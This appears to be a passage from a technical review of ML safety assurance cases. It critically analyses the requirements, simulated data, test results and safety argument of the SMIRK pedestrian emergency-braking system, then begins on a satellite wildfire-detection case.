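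The first rating is debatable. An emergency brake is most useful when the driver has not seen the pedestrian, and that driver can't compensate if the system misses the pedestrian too. But a driver whose system misses a pedestrian is no worse off than one without the system, unless the driver has come to rely on it.

In place of a list of allocated safety requirements, the SMIRK case contains only the two hazards and the decision to control both through ML safety requirements. There are two of these at the top level:

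- The component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives a time to collision of less than four seconds.
- The component shall reject false positives that do not resemble the training data.

Borg and colleagues match the first ML requirement to the "if" in the system requirement and the second to the "only if". The second match is incomplete, because a life-size cardboard figure in the road would resemble the training data, and braking for it would violate the system requirement but not the ML requirement. The two ML requirements can also conflict when a real pedestrian looks unlike anyone in the training data. The first requires the component to identify the person, but the mechanism that serves the second is designed to reject unfamiliar input.

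The team then divided these into six performance and four robustness requirements, many of them adapted from an earlier study. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) came from Bosch and the University of York and describes a process that preceded AMLAS. It considers a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing on a British road in daylight. From the requirement that the car stop if somebody is crossing, it derives 17 numbered requirements for the detector and its data. It sets aside the danger of the car stopping unnecessarily, which SMIRK's developers took into account.

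| SMIRK's requirement | Range | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy | 80 m | An example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Miss at most 7% of pedestrians | 50 m | Inspired by earlier work from members of the team |
| Produce at most 0.1% false positives per image | 80 m | Inspired by the same earlier work |
| In 99% of sequences of five images, miss a pedestrian in no more than one image | 80 m | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
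| Place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position | 80 m | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Process at least 10 images a second | None given | The team's view that a faster rate would barely shorten the braking distance |
| Perform as required throughout the operating domain | 50 m | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Identify pedestrians in any upright pose | 50 m | An AMLAS example, which covered all poses |
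| Identify pedestrians of any size | 50 m | Added during a document inspection |
| Identify pedestrians of any appearance | 50 m | Added during a document inspection |

### Borrowed numbers

The 93% target has the weakest support. Hawkins and colleagues use the figure to illustrate how to phrase a requirement, and state that examples in the guidance serve only to clarify it. They give no reason for choosing 93%, and the requirements in the 2020 study contain no such figure. Borg and colleagues say they validated the target empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Such validation can show that a model is able to reach 93%, but not that reaching it makes a car safe enough.

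SMIRK's system requirement also does not state how much risk is acceptable, though Hawkins and colleagues call such a statement important. It is written as an absolute rule, but the performance requirements beneath it permit errors, and no calculation connects those errors to the rule.

The effect of those errors on the road depends on how they are distributed. According to the article, a single image is enough to start the brake. If the detector missed 7% of images at random, it would usually find the pedestrian in the next image a tenth of a second later, after a car at 70 km/h had travelled about two metres. But if it missed the same 7% of people in every image, the car would never brake for them. The rule about five consecutive images reduces this danger but still permits failure in 1% of sequences. A detector could therefore meet all six performance requirements and fail to detect one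 pedestrian in a hundred in any image. The team's test tables apply a looser limit of 3%, which would allow three in a hundred.

Gauerhof and colleagues gave a reason for each of their numbers, but those reasons were specific to their car. They chose 50 metres as the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h, slowing by 20 km/h every second. At that rate the car would stop in 25 metres, and 50 metres is how far it would travel in the same three seconds without slowing down. The larger figure is safer because it leaves another second and a half for the decision to brake. However, SMIRK brakes at full power from speeds of up to 70 km/h, so a comfortable stop from 60 km/h doesn't justify its 50-metre limit.

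SMIRK's other distance, 80 metres, is easier to explain. Its threshold for time to collision is four seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h travels 78 metres. The threshold comes from an earlier braking system that SMIRK copies in outline, and Borg and colleagues also checked it against braking distances at different speeds. The distance and time limits don't always agree. If a pedestrian runs at 15 km/h towards a car travelling at 70 km/h, the time to collision drops below four seconds at 94 metres, where none of the limits on accuracy or misses applies yet.

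The tolerance of one missed image in five changed meaning too. The camera in the 2020 study's car took 30 images a second, and a later component ignored changes that lasted only one image. SMIRK's camera takes 10 images a second, so five images last half a second instead of a sixth, and no later component smooths over the gaps. The 50-centimetre limit seems to matter less in SMIRK than in the original, because SMIRK's radar tracks where the object is and the detector passes on only whether it is a pedestrian.

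None of SMIRK's four robustness requirements covers failures, whereas Gauerhof and colleagues had earlier required their detector to keep working despite defined failures elsewhere in the system, such as a scratched lens.

Reusing published requirements saved work, and Borg and colleagues wanted other researchers to be able to compare the two studies. But under AMLAS, a team should derive its targets from the hazards of its own system, and this team took most of them from elsewhere and then checked that they were feasible.

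### One pedestrian on a clear day

SMIRK's operating domain is a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, running through open green fields. The weather is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. The car drives at no more than 70 km/h and meets no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Pedestrians who hesitate halfway across, turn back, or sit or lie on the road are outside the domain.

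Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case. They describe SMIRK as a minimal first version and hope that others will use it to study how a safety case has to change as the operating domain grows.

The SMIRK developers also took the domain's pedestrian population from the simulator's object catalogue, rather than from traffic observations or accident statistics. The population consisted of eight figures: men and women in three styles of clothing, a boy and a male road worker.

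### Data made to fit

Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD, a public collection of real driving videos, and then checked the collection against their strict data requirements. They judged the requirements on camera format and position satisfied, but found problems with almost all the others. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, so they lacked some British types of crossing. Most pedestrians were closer than the 50 metres at which the car had to decide. The videos showed no fog, nobody running and no people with disabilities. The researchers also could not establish how carefully the labels had been checked. They concluded that a public data set like JAAD was not sufficient for their safety requirements.

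SMIRK's developers avoided these problems by generating every image themselves. They wrote 20 data requirements, again mostly adapted from the 2020 study, under the four properties that AMLAS requires:

- **Relevant:** each image shows a road in the operating domain from the car's own camera position, with no more than one pedestrian.
- **Complete:** the images cover every type of pedestrian in the domain, every viewing angle, distances from 10 to 100 metres, and paces from standing still to 15 km/h.
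- **Balanced:** men, women and different ages are fairly represented, and there are images both with and without pedestrians.
- **Accurate:** every label is correct, and each box encloses the whole pedestrian and is no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

Gauerhof and colleagues had asked for a "sufficient" range of pedestrians or conditions, but Borg and colleagues removed the word to make the requirements more specific. They could require all types of pedestrian because the simulator's catalogue had only eight. Most practical systems cannot achieve completeness, but SMIRK came close because its requirements only had to cover what was in the catalogue. A team whose car will drive on public roads cannot limit its requirements this way.

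Scripts then generated 616 scenarios for each figure. The pedestrian crosses from the left in 280 of them, which cover every combination of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances from the car, and another 280 repeat these crossings from the right. In the remaining 56, the pedestrian walks or runs along the road, towards the car or away from it, at four speeds and seven positions across the road. The eight figures gave 4,928 scenarios in total. The team added 100 more in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road. The simulator recorded 10 images a second and marked which pixels belonged to the pedestrian, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand. The data set is about 185 GB.

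The scenarios do not match every requirement. The slowest pedestrian moves at one metre a second, so nobody stands still, although the team's description of SMIRK identifies stationary pedestrians as difficult for some detection systems. The car never moves during the recordings. One requirement is for images that reflect the effects of system failures, but the team describes no such images in its account of how it generated the data.

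### Splitting the data by figure

The simulator's images look so alike that a random split would have put near copies of the same picture in the development, internal test and verification data. Borg and colleagues therefore divided the data by pedestrian figure, so that each test used figures that were new to the detector.

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
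| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

The verification data are a demanding test of whether the detector recognises people it has never seen, especially whether a model trained only on adults recognises a child. They test little else, because the road, light, camera and 616 routes are the same in all three data sets.

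The split also undermines the claim that the data are balanced. Borg and colleagues compare their pedestrians with Swedish statistics, in which men over 19 account for 57% of pedestrian deaths, women over 19 for 31%, and children and young people for 12%. The shares in the SMIRK data are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. These shares reflect the catalogue's four men, three women and one boy, each of whom appears in the same number of scenarios, although the team presents them as a deliberate compromise between the pattern of deaths and fairness to women. They also describe all three data sets combined. Balance matters most in the development data, the only data the model learns from, where the pedestrians are two men, one woman and no children.

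### What never appears on the simulated road

A detector also has to learn what is not a pedestrian, using negative examples, which are images or parts of images that contain no pedestrian. Real footage supplies these without extra effort, since streets have bins, posts, dogs and shadows. In the simulator, objects appear only if someone scripts them, and the background hardly changes apart from drifting clouds.

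In the development data, 1.98% of the images had no pedestrian. Most of these showed an empty road, and the cylinder appeared in 0.23%. Borg and colleagues found in experiments that the model needed the cylinder images to tell pedestrians from simple shapes.

The SMIRK team concludes that simulator data particularly limit the validity of negative examples, and considers how to write requirements for such examples an open question. The limitation affects the part of SMIRK's system requirement about not braking unnecessarily more than the part about braking for pedestrians. The evidence that SMIRK avoids unnecessary braking comes from five geometric shapes, while thousands of scenarios with animated people show that it brakes when it should. The team mentions animals and traffic cones as objects that might cause ghost braking, but only the cone has a rough equivalent among the shapes.

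The radar adds a similar difficulty because all the pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes share a simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed their system test results.

### Inspections as evidence

The SMIRK team validated its ML safety requirements and justified its data requirements through Fagan inspections, a formal document review method from 1976. It held one inspection for the system requirements and one for the data specification.

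The reviewers came from the partner organisations and all worked in automotive research and development. The lead authors introduced the document and a checklist, and assigned each reviewer a perspective suited to their expertise. Each reviewer then read the document alone and noted problems. Two weeks later they met to go through the whole text and compare findings. The authors corrected the problems, and whoever had found each one checked the correction.

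Because the reviewers first worked separately, the team could also estimate how many problems they had all overlooked. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. In its simplest form, if one reviewer finds n₁ problems, another finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two reviewers find 20 and 15 problems, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. Borg and colleagues used their estimate to judge how much work was left but do not report it.

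The inspections led to the robustness requirements on size and appearance. However, every reviewer belonged to an organisation that was building SMIRK, and inspections are better suited to finding gaps and unclear wording than to judging whether 93% is high enough.

AMLAS's other validation method, simulating a system that meets the requirements, could address that question, and SMIRK's developers were well placed to try it. They could have replaced the detector with an artificial one that missed exactly 7% of pedestrians, then counted the collisions. They did run the finished system through simulated scenarios, but that didn't test the worst model their requirements would accept.

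### Size, effort and assumptions

Borg and colleagues conclude that even such a restricted operating domain leads to a considerable safety case. Their article presenting the case is 69 journal pages long. They mention substantial documentation but don't report working hours or costs, so a company couldn't use the article to plan a budget.

The SMIRK team found AMLAS workable alongside ISO 21448, a car industry standard that was still under development at the time. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for instance because a camera cannot recognise a pedestrian. The team followed ISO 21448 for the whole system and used AMLAS to determine what evidence the machine learning needed. They built a prototype before introducing either, and found that this made the later safety engineering faster.

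The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can completely stall a project like this. The researchers largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what, which they accept weakens the validity of the work. No partner would commit to storing the data long term until the national organisation AI Sweden agreed to do so.

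The safety case is complete only for the machine-learned component, and it depends on several assumptions. The largest is that the surrounding development fully met ISO 26262, the established standard for hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. RISE states that showing conformity was outside the project's scope, but a manufacturer would have to demonstrate it. The manufacturer could also now use ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, which BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies to an object detector.

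Both the pedestrian detector and the anomaly detector use third-party open-source code, and the team similarly assumed that the organisation developing the car could assure external tools. The simulator is a more serious case because it produced the training data, the labels and the test results. Hawkins and colleagues note that a simulator used in this way might need its own assurance or approval. An error in how it draws pedestrians would affect all three data sets, and no test inside the simulator could reveal it.

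Borg and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of the safety case, because ISO 21448 excludes them, and gave security a low priority. The safety case therefore does not cover someone altering the camera's input to hide a pedestrian or make the car brake unnecessarily. They planned to use SMIRK to study such attacks later.

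## What the SMIRK tests showed and where the argument is thin

The SMIRK team tested the pedestrian detector and the anomaly detector on stored images, then ran the complete system through scenarios in the simulator. The image tests belong to AMLAS stage 5, which calls for testers independent of the developers. The engineers who led these tests came from Infotiv and had no part in developing the model, which Semcon and RISE built. All three organisations were partners in the project, so the testers still had an interest in its success.

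### Scoring a detection

For each image, the testers compared the box that the detector drew with the true box from the simulator. Their measure was intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that the two boxes cover

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Borg and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 after discussing example pictures. A box that reaches the threshold counts as a true positive, any other box counts as a false positive even if there is a person inside it, and a pedestrian without a box counts as a miss.

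A false positive can therefore mean that the detector mistook a pyramid for a person, or that it found a real person but drew the box badly. Only the first mistake can cause ghost braking. In one of the team's examples, a single stray pixel below a pedestrian's visible arm probably stretches the true box so far that the detector's box scores only 0.3. If that pedestrian were in the car's path, SMIRK would be right to brake.

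The published counts must include these people with poor bounding boxes twice, as both misses and false positives, because true positives and misses add up exactly to the number of images with a pedestrian. Within 80 metres, this double counting affects only about two dozen images.

### Results on the verification images

Of the 208,884 images in the verification data, 202,712 show a pedestrian, who is a woman in business clothes, a boy or a male road worker. By subtraction, about 1,000 of the others show a cube or a pyramid, and the rest show an empty road.

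| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

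The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, but adding the anomaly detector brought the component well within it. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met all its requirements.

The team calculated the percentages by dividing the number of identified pedestrians by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. In the images that show a pedestrian, the detector alone found 99.9% of pedestrians and the full component found 98.0%.

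The same choice of denominator makes the false positive rate look low. The breakdown by figure implies that 306 of the 330 false positives within 80 metres came from images of shapes. There were only about 708 such images, so the detector mistook a shape for a person in about 43% of them. On the internal test data, with a sphere and a cone, the same calculation gives 60%.

One likely cause is how the team set the confidence threshold, the score a box needs to count as a detection. The team chose 0.448 to keep false positives within the limit on the development data. The only shape in those data was the cylinder, which the detector had already learned to ignore.

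SMIRK's protection against ghost braking therefore depends almost entirely on the anomaly detector, which rejected every shape in both test sets. However, the detector does not check anything closer than 10 metres, and the shapes in these images started at least that far from the car, so the image tests provide little evidence about ghost braking at closer range.

### The cost of the anomaly detector

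Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. It added nine misses for every false positive it removed. Borg and colleagues report these counts but do not discuss the trade-off.

The breakdown of the SMIRK test results by type of pedestrian shows which groups fared worst. The groups are labelled "males", "females" and "children", but each consists of a single pedestrian figure in the verification data.

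| Figure | Misses at all distances, detector alone | With the anomaly detector | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male road worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

The road worker accounts for 92% of the misses added by the anomaly detector. The pedestrian detector alone missed him less often than either of the other two figures, so the problem was not in recognising him as a person. The anomaly detector then rejected those correct detections. The article doesn't explain why, but the anomaly detector was trained on three figures in casual and business clothes, and his work clothes were probably too different.

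All the added misses lie within 50 metres. The article does not state how many images show the worker at that range, but its tables imply that 87,012 images show a pedestrian within 50 metres and that 28,964 of these show the boy. If the woman and the worker appear equally often in the rest, each appears in about 29,000 images, and SMIRK misses the worker in almost 9% of his. The team also counts empty-road images in the denominator, which lowers the figure to just over 8%.

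Both estimates exceed the 7% limit on misses, but that limit applies to the component as a whole, which passes at 3.2%. The worker's result therefore does not contradict the team's verdict on the component. It does cast doubt on whether SMIRK meets a robustness requirement to identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. That requirement sets no maximum miss rate, so the team had to judge whether the results satisfied it.

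Borg and colleagues examined children, whom they call the most troublesome group, and showed that SMIRK missed the boy figure in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres. Across all distances, the boy is the hardest figure to detect, but 4,035 of the 4,329 misses occur beyond 80 metres, where the requirements no longer apply. Within 80 metres, SMIRK misses the worker figure almost nine times as often as the boy.

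The group labels may have hidden the problem. Taken at face value, the results show 2,600 misses for males and 87 for females, a large gap in a project that gave fairness a high priority. But each group contained only one pedestrian figure, so the gap could come from sex, clothing or something else. A label such as "road worker" would at least have pointed to clothing as a possible cause.

In the developers' internal tests, the anomaly detector added only 21 misses across 135,139 images of a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual. Keeping some human figures entirely for verification exposed a weakness that these tests could not.

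Adding the worker to the development data would probably solve the problem for him, but another unfamiliar figure could cause it again. The threshold for rejecting an object also needs attention, because the team set it so that the anomaly detector rejected roughly as many validation images as there were outliers among them. This method doesn't account for how many unfamiliar people the detector will reject.

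### Misses that come in runs

The component's rate of repeated misses within five images was 2.3%, which fails the written requirement of 1% but meets the looser 3% limit in the results table. The published journal article contains both limits and does not explain the difference. The detector alone, at 0.13%, would have met the written requirement.

The anomaly detector added 3,298 failing sequences. If the misses of the worker had been spread randomly among the images of him within 50 metres, they would have produced fewer than 2,000, so many of the misses must have occurred close together.

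Clustering makes the misses more dangerous, because a long run of them could keep the car from braking at all. Once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it also keeps treating that object as one, so a single wrong rejection can last for the whole encounter. If the testers scored each image separately, the worker's miss rate understates how often the car would fail to brake for him.

### Driving the simulated car

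The team defined six variables for the tests of the complete system: the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction, starting side and distance, and the speed of the car. Their values allow 2,430 combinations. The team reduced these to 25 scenarios by pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values from different variables at least once. Borg and colleagues describe the coverage as complete, but the six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs, and 25 scenarios can include at most 25 of them.

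In each of the 25 scenarios, the car would hit the pedestrian unless SMIRK braked. SMIRK braked in all of them, as soon as the radar's estimate of the time to collision fell below four seconds, and the car avoided a collision in 23.

In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car moving at 16 metres per second (58 km/h). The car was still travelling at 15.99 metres per second when it hit the pedestrian. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second before the impact.

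SMIRK passed both tests. To pass, it only had to start emergency braking, and the system safety requirement also specifies only that it brake. Borg and colleagues explain that SMIRK should reduce the speed when it cannot avoid a collision, but they set no minimum reduction, so a system that touched the brakes an instant before impact would pass.

The short starting distance does not fully explain the first collision. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared, a typical rate on a dry road, would have slowed to about 3 or 4 metres per second before it reached the runner. This car hit the runner at 15.99 metres per second, so the brakes can hardly have acted. The team recorded no delay, but it measured from when the radar first reported a time to collision below four seconds, so its measure would not include a late radar report. Any such fault would lie outside the machine-learned component,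 and so outside the AMLAS safety case, but it would be just as dangerous to the pedestrian.

Many of the successful tests were fairly easy. In 13 of the 25 tests, the car started at 6 metres per second (22 km/h) or less, on a simulated country road where it may drive at 70 km/h. Only four started above 54 km/h, and one of those ended in the collision with the runner.

The system tests give some evidence that SMIRK brakes for the road worker. He appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time. The team repeated every scenario once with random changes of up to 10% in its numerical values, and SMIRK braked for him in those four runs too. But a system that failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters would still pass all eight runs almost half the time.

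Another 13 scenarios put a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid on a collision course with the car. SMIRK did not brake for any of them in the original runs or the repeats. The repeats with pedestrians also passed, but the article gives collision figures only for the original 25 runs, and a repeat could have met the pass criterion even if it ended in a collision.

None of the scenarios tests whether SMIRK brakes unnecessarily for a pedestrian. The system requirement allows braking only when a collision is imminent, but every pedestrian in these tests was on a collision course. The tests could usefully include a pedestrian who walks close to the road but stays clear of the car.

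Processing was fast enough to meet the required rate of 10 images per second, which allows 100 milliseconds per image. The median time was 22 milliseconds and the longest was 51.6. These times come from the simulation, so a manufacturer would have to measure them again on a car's own computer.

### What the team recorded as errors

SMIRK's erroneous behaviour log covers three weaknesses:

- **People at the edge of the image.** The detector misses 16% of pedestrians who are only partly in view, and the anomaly detector raises this to 22%.
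- **Distant children.** A child far from the car occupies only a few pixels.
- **Objects within 10 metres.** The anomaly detector could not reliably separate pedestrians from cylinders at close range, because most of its training images showed people further away.

The first group, which the team calls "occluded", includes only people whose bounding box touches the edge of the image. They need not be hidden behind an object such as a parked car or a tree.

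The log omits the road worker, although within SMIRK's required range the system missed him more times than it made errors in all three of these groups. A designer who relied on the log would have no reason to prepare for an anomaly detector that rejects people in unfamiliar clothes.

### Learning to read the scores

Borg and colleagues spent substantial time getting everyone in the project to understand the scores the same way, and recommend that other organisations train their staff. Newcomers found it hard to accept that a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. The team eventually used "false positive" only for the model and "ghost braking" for the car.

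SMIRK's requirement is stated in false positives per image because the usual false positive rate isn't meaningful for an object detector. That rate divides false alarms by all the cases in which the correct answer was "nothing there", and an image contains countless places without a pedestrian. The number of false positives per image depends heavily on how many images contain something that the detector could mistake for a person.

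The article reports some of these counts inconsistently. Its text describes the 330 false positives within 80 metres as a roughly equal mix of pyramids and children, but its tables attribute only five of them to children. The description fits the 990 false positives at all distances much better. One table also gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres where others give 2,927. The correct figure is 2,927, because only that figure and the true positives add up to the number of pedestrians at that range.

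Neither slip changes a verdict. But nearly all of the detector's false positives within the required range were shapes that could have caused ghost braking, and an assessor who read only the text would believe that many of them were harmless.

### Safety decisions inside a formula

Training produces a series of slightly different models, and software keeps the one with the highest score on a formula called the fitness function. The default in YOLOv5 is

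fitness = 0.1 × AP(0.5) + 0.9 × AP(0.5 to 0.95).

AP is average precision, the kind of score used in the road-sign example, and the numbers in brackets are the IoU thresholds. The second term averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so the default strongly favours models that draw tight boxes.

SMIRK's developers used AP(0.5) alone. This metric favours finding pedestrians over outlining them precisely, which suits a system whose radar already tracks the object's position. Borg and colleagues considered adding terms for fairness or pedestrian size, but they preferred a formula that was easy to understand. They conclude that model selection involves fundamental trade-offs and that the whole team has to agree on them.

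Their results suggest that this lesson should extend beyond the fitness function, which covers only the pedestrian detector. SMIRK's largest trade-off between the two hazards came from the anomaly detector, whose threshold the team chose separately using a rule about outliers. No single measure compared complete versions of SMIRK by how many pedestrians they would miss and how often they would brake for nothing. Average precision could not do this alone, because it does not reflect how harmful each kind of error is on the road.

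### The final argument

The article's appendix sets out the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The argument divides into development and deployment branches below the standard AMLAS top claim.

The development branch covers the ML safety requirements, data, training and verification. The inspection described earlier supports the claim that the requirements are valid, and the test results support the claim that the model meets them. Borg and colleagues say they rely on testing because formal methods are not yet mature enough for a model as complex as YOLOv5, which has about 7.5 million parameters.

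Some of the claims have weak support. The evidence cited directly under the claim that SMIRK rejects unfamiliar objects is the design of the anomaly detector and the checks around it, which shows only how the system should work. The test results that show whether it does are elsewhere in the argument. The claim that the test platform represents SMIRK's operating platform holds almost automatically, because SMIRK operates only in the simulator. The same claim for a real car would need much more evidence.

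The deployment branch has the most serious gap. It claims that the system detects the model's predicted errors and responds to them acceptably, and it relies on the anomaly detector for both. The acceptable response is not to brake and to leave the driver in control. That is right when the object is a pyramid, but when the anomaly detector wrongly rejects a road worker, the same response produces the missed-pedestrian hazard that the safety case is meant to control. The argument includes no check on the anomaly detector's mistakes.

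The first version of SMIRK can only brake at full power or do nothing, though it could have been designed to warn the driver or brake gently when uncertain. Someone therefore has to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable to avoid one case of ghost braking. The safety case contains separate limits for the two errors but no comparison between them.

Borg and colleagues claim to have provided sufficient evidence that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe in its operating domain. AI Sweden, which hosts the data, describes the safety case on its *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* page as "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals. Even the weaker claim of sufficient evidence depends on applying the looser limit to consecutive images and accepting the results for the road worker.

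### How far the results extend

Borg and colleagues did not systematically examine how the safety case would change for a real vehicle. They expect the requirements to carry over and the work on data and deployment to change most. The false-positive results make the second expectation plausible, since a real road has many more kinds of unfamiliar objects than two or three shapes.

The choice of simulator may also affect the results. The team cites its earlier work, in which very similar scenarios gave considerably different results in different simulators. It recommends moving SMIRK to other simulators and comparing the results with physical tests in controlled surroundings.

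SMIRK also works alone, while a modern car combines many assistance systems that share sensors and brakes. The team left open how the safety case would change if one argument had to cover several of these systems. SMIRK is written in Python, which Borg and colleagues consider a poor choice for safety-critical systems. A manufacturer would have to rewrite it, probably in C under strict coding rules, and repeat tests on the new version.

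The journal's referees provided the outside review of the safety case. Referees can check whether the method and reasoning are sound, but the article does not describe an assessment by a safety authority or certification body. Borg and colleagues published the code and test reports, so others can examine the evidence, which companies rarely allow. The calculations about the road worker are possible only because the article reports its results in such detail.

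### Later use of SMIRK

*PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) builds on SMIRK's data with a method for finding and classifying pedestrian crossings in video from real cars. The method converts people's movements into a pattern resembling a barcode, then looks for the closest match in a library of known crossings.

They started with SMIRK's 4,928 scenarios but judged that these didn't represent a city junction well enough, because each contains only one pedestrian. They therefore created MoreSMIRK, a library of 104 simulated sequences in which up to three people cross from either side. They then tested the method on PIE, a collection of real driving videos with more than 150 annotated crossings.

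The criticism concerns a city setting that SMIRK's operating domain excludes, so it does not count against the original safety case. It does show that little of that case would hold in a wider domain. Even SMIRK's rule of treating a rejected object as a permanent anomaly would need revision if several pedestrians were in view, because the rule depends on each scenario containing only one object.

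Gu and colleagues reuse the images but do not change the safety argument. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which concerns safety arguments for a newer kind of driving model, cites both SMIRK publications. The code for repeating the image tests is in the project's public repository, but AI Sweden offers the original images to its partner organisations, so other researchers would first have to arrange access or regenerate them in the simulator.

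## A full case written by the method's authors with developers: the satellite wildfire alert

SMIRK's developers were not involved in creating AMLAS, but two of the method's authors, Richard Hawkins and Chiara Picardi of the University of York, helped to write the safety case for a satellite wildfire alert. They worked with Lucy Donnell and Murray Ireland of Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow. In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) call it the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learned component, although SMIRK's had appeared the year before. The satellites existed only as a mission design and a simulation.

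### What the satellites would do

Eight CubeSats, small satellites built to a standard size, would circle the Earth at 450 km. Each would photograph the ground every five seconds in visible and infrared light. Software on board would cut each picture into tiles of 48 by 48 pixels, and a neural network would label every pixel as fire or not fire, producing a mask that shows where in the picture the fire is. Other software would turn the mask into a short text alert with the fire's location and the time, and send it to a ground station ahead of all other data. The alert would then go to the response authority, such as a fire service, which would decide how to act on it.

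The network runs on the satellite because the radio link is limited. A full picture is 20.4 megabytes and an alert is 5 kilobytes. During an eight-minute pass over the ground station, a satellite can send about 30 pictures, but 30 alerts take only 0.12 seconds. NASA's existing alternative, FIRMS, finds fires in images from larger satellites after the images reach the ground. It reports a fire about three hours after a satellite observes it. Because those satellites pass infrequently, Hawkins and colleagues estimate that the longest wait is about 51 hours.

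The safety case considers only Oregon. In *A Modular Toolbox for On-Board Data Processing and Information Extraction*, Ireland, Donnell and colleagues (2022) say they chose it for its many recent wildfires, which burned 400,000 hectares and killed 11 people in 2020 alone.

### Two hazards and four requirements

If the system misses a fire or puts it in the wrong place, the fire service responds late. The delay endangers people and property in the fire's path, and the crews who have to fight a larger fire. A false alarm can harm people elsewhere by delaying the response to a real fire. Hawkins (2023) points out in *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management* that it can also send firefighters into dangerous places unnecessarily. If false alarms are frequent, operators may start to ignore the alerts or switch the system off.

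The wildfire team set four system safety requirements and allocated three of them, in part, to the network.

| The system must | The network must | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 m of its true position | Mark no point 6 pixels (180 m) or more outside the real fire | The accuracy that Ireland and colleagues attribute to FIRMS |
| Alert the emergency services within 3 hours of a fire's start | No requirement | An improvement on FIRMS in most cases |
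| Identify 95% of the active fires that the camera captures | Detect 95% of real fires that meet the Schroeder conditions, an accepted threshold for labelling fires in satellite data | FIRMS misses 5% |
| Raise no more than 52 false alarms a month | Report fire in a frame without one no more than 52 times a month | The FIRMS average for the United States |

For robustness, the network must also perform this well across specified land types, fire sizes, fire intensities, cloud levels, times of day and seasons.

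These targets have a better basis than most of SMIRK's, because requiring a new service to perform at least as well as the one in use is a defensible standard of acceptable risk. However, the way the team compared the two services was flawed.

FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires a month in the United States, of which about 52 are false. The team allows the new system the same number of false detections in Oregon alone, which has less than 3% of the country's area. Oregon has more wildfires than its area would suggest, but the limit is still far looser than the FIRMS record. A limit of about 1% of detections would have matched the FIRMS rate.

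The location requirement allows a total error of 200 metres. The network's mask may be 180 metres out, which leaves only 20 metres for every other source of error, including the satellite's estimate of where its camera is pointing. From 450 km up, an error of 0.003 degrees in that estimate moves the reported position by more than 20 metres. The data requirements also allow the labels to be up to 180 metres out. A network could therefore pass even if its mask was 180 metres from a label that was itself 180 metres from the fire.

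Meeting the three-hour requirement depends mainly on how often the satellites pass and how quickly the alert travels, so the team left it to the safety case for the whole system. Showing there that the requirement is met would be difficult because the network's operating domain excludes night. Without another service, a fire that starts at dusk would go unreported until morning.

Coverage is also uncertain. The satellites move 35.7 km over the ground between pictures, but each picture is stated to cover only 32.5 by 19.6 km, which would leave gaps of at least 3 km. Ireland and colleagues describe an unbroken strip, and the stated frame size in pixels would mean each picture covers more ground, so one of the figures may be wrong. A fire in a gap would not count as a miss, because the 95% requirement covers only fires that the camera captures.

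### An operating domain that leaves out parts of Oregon

Besides night, the operating domain excludes desert, sea and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. The satellites would photograph both desert and sea, because Oregon has a large area of desert in the southeast and a Pacific coast. The only forest listed in the operating domain is temperate rainforest, although much of the forest east of Oregon's Cascade mountains is dry pine.

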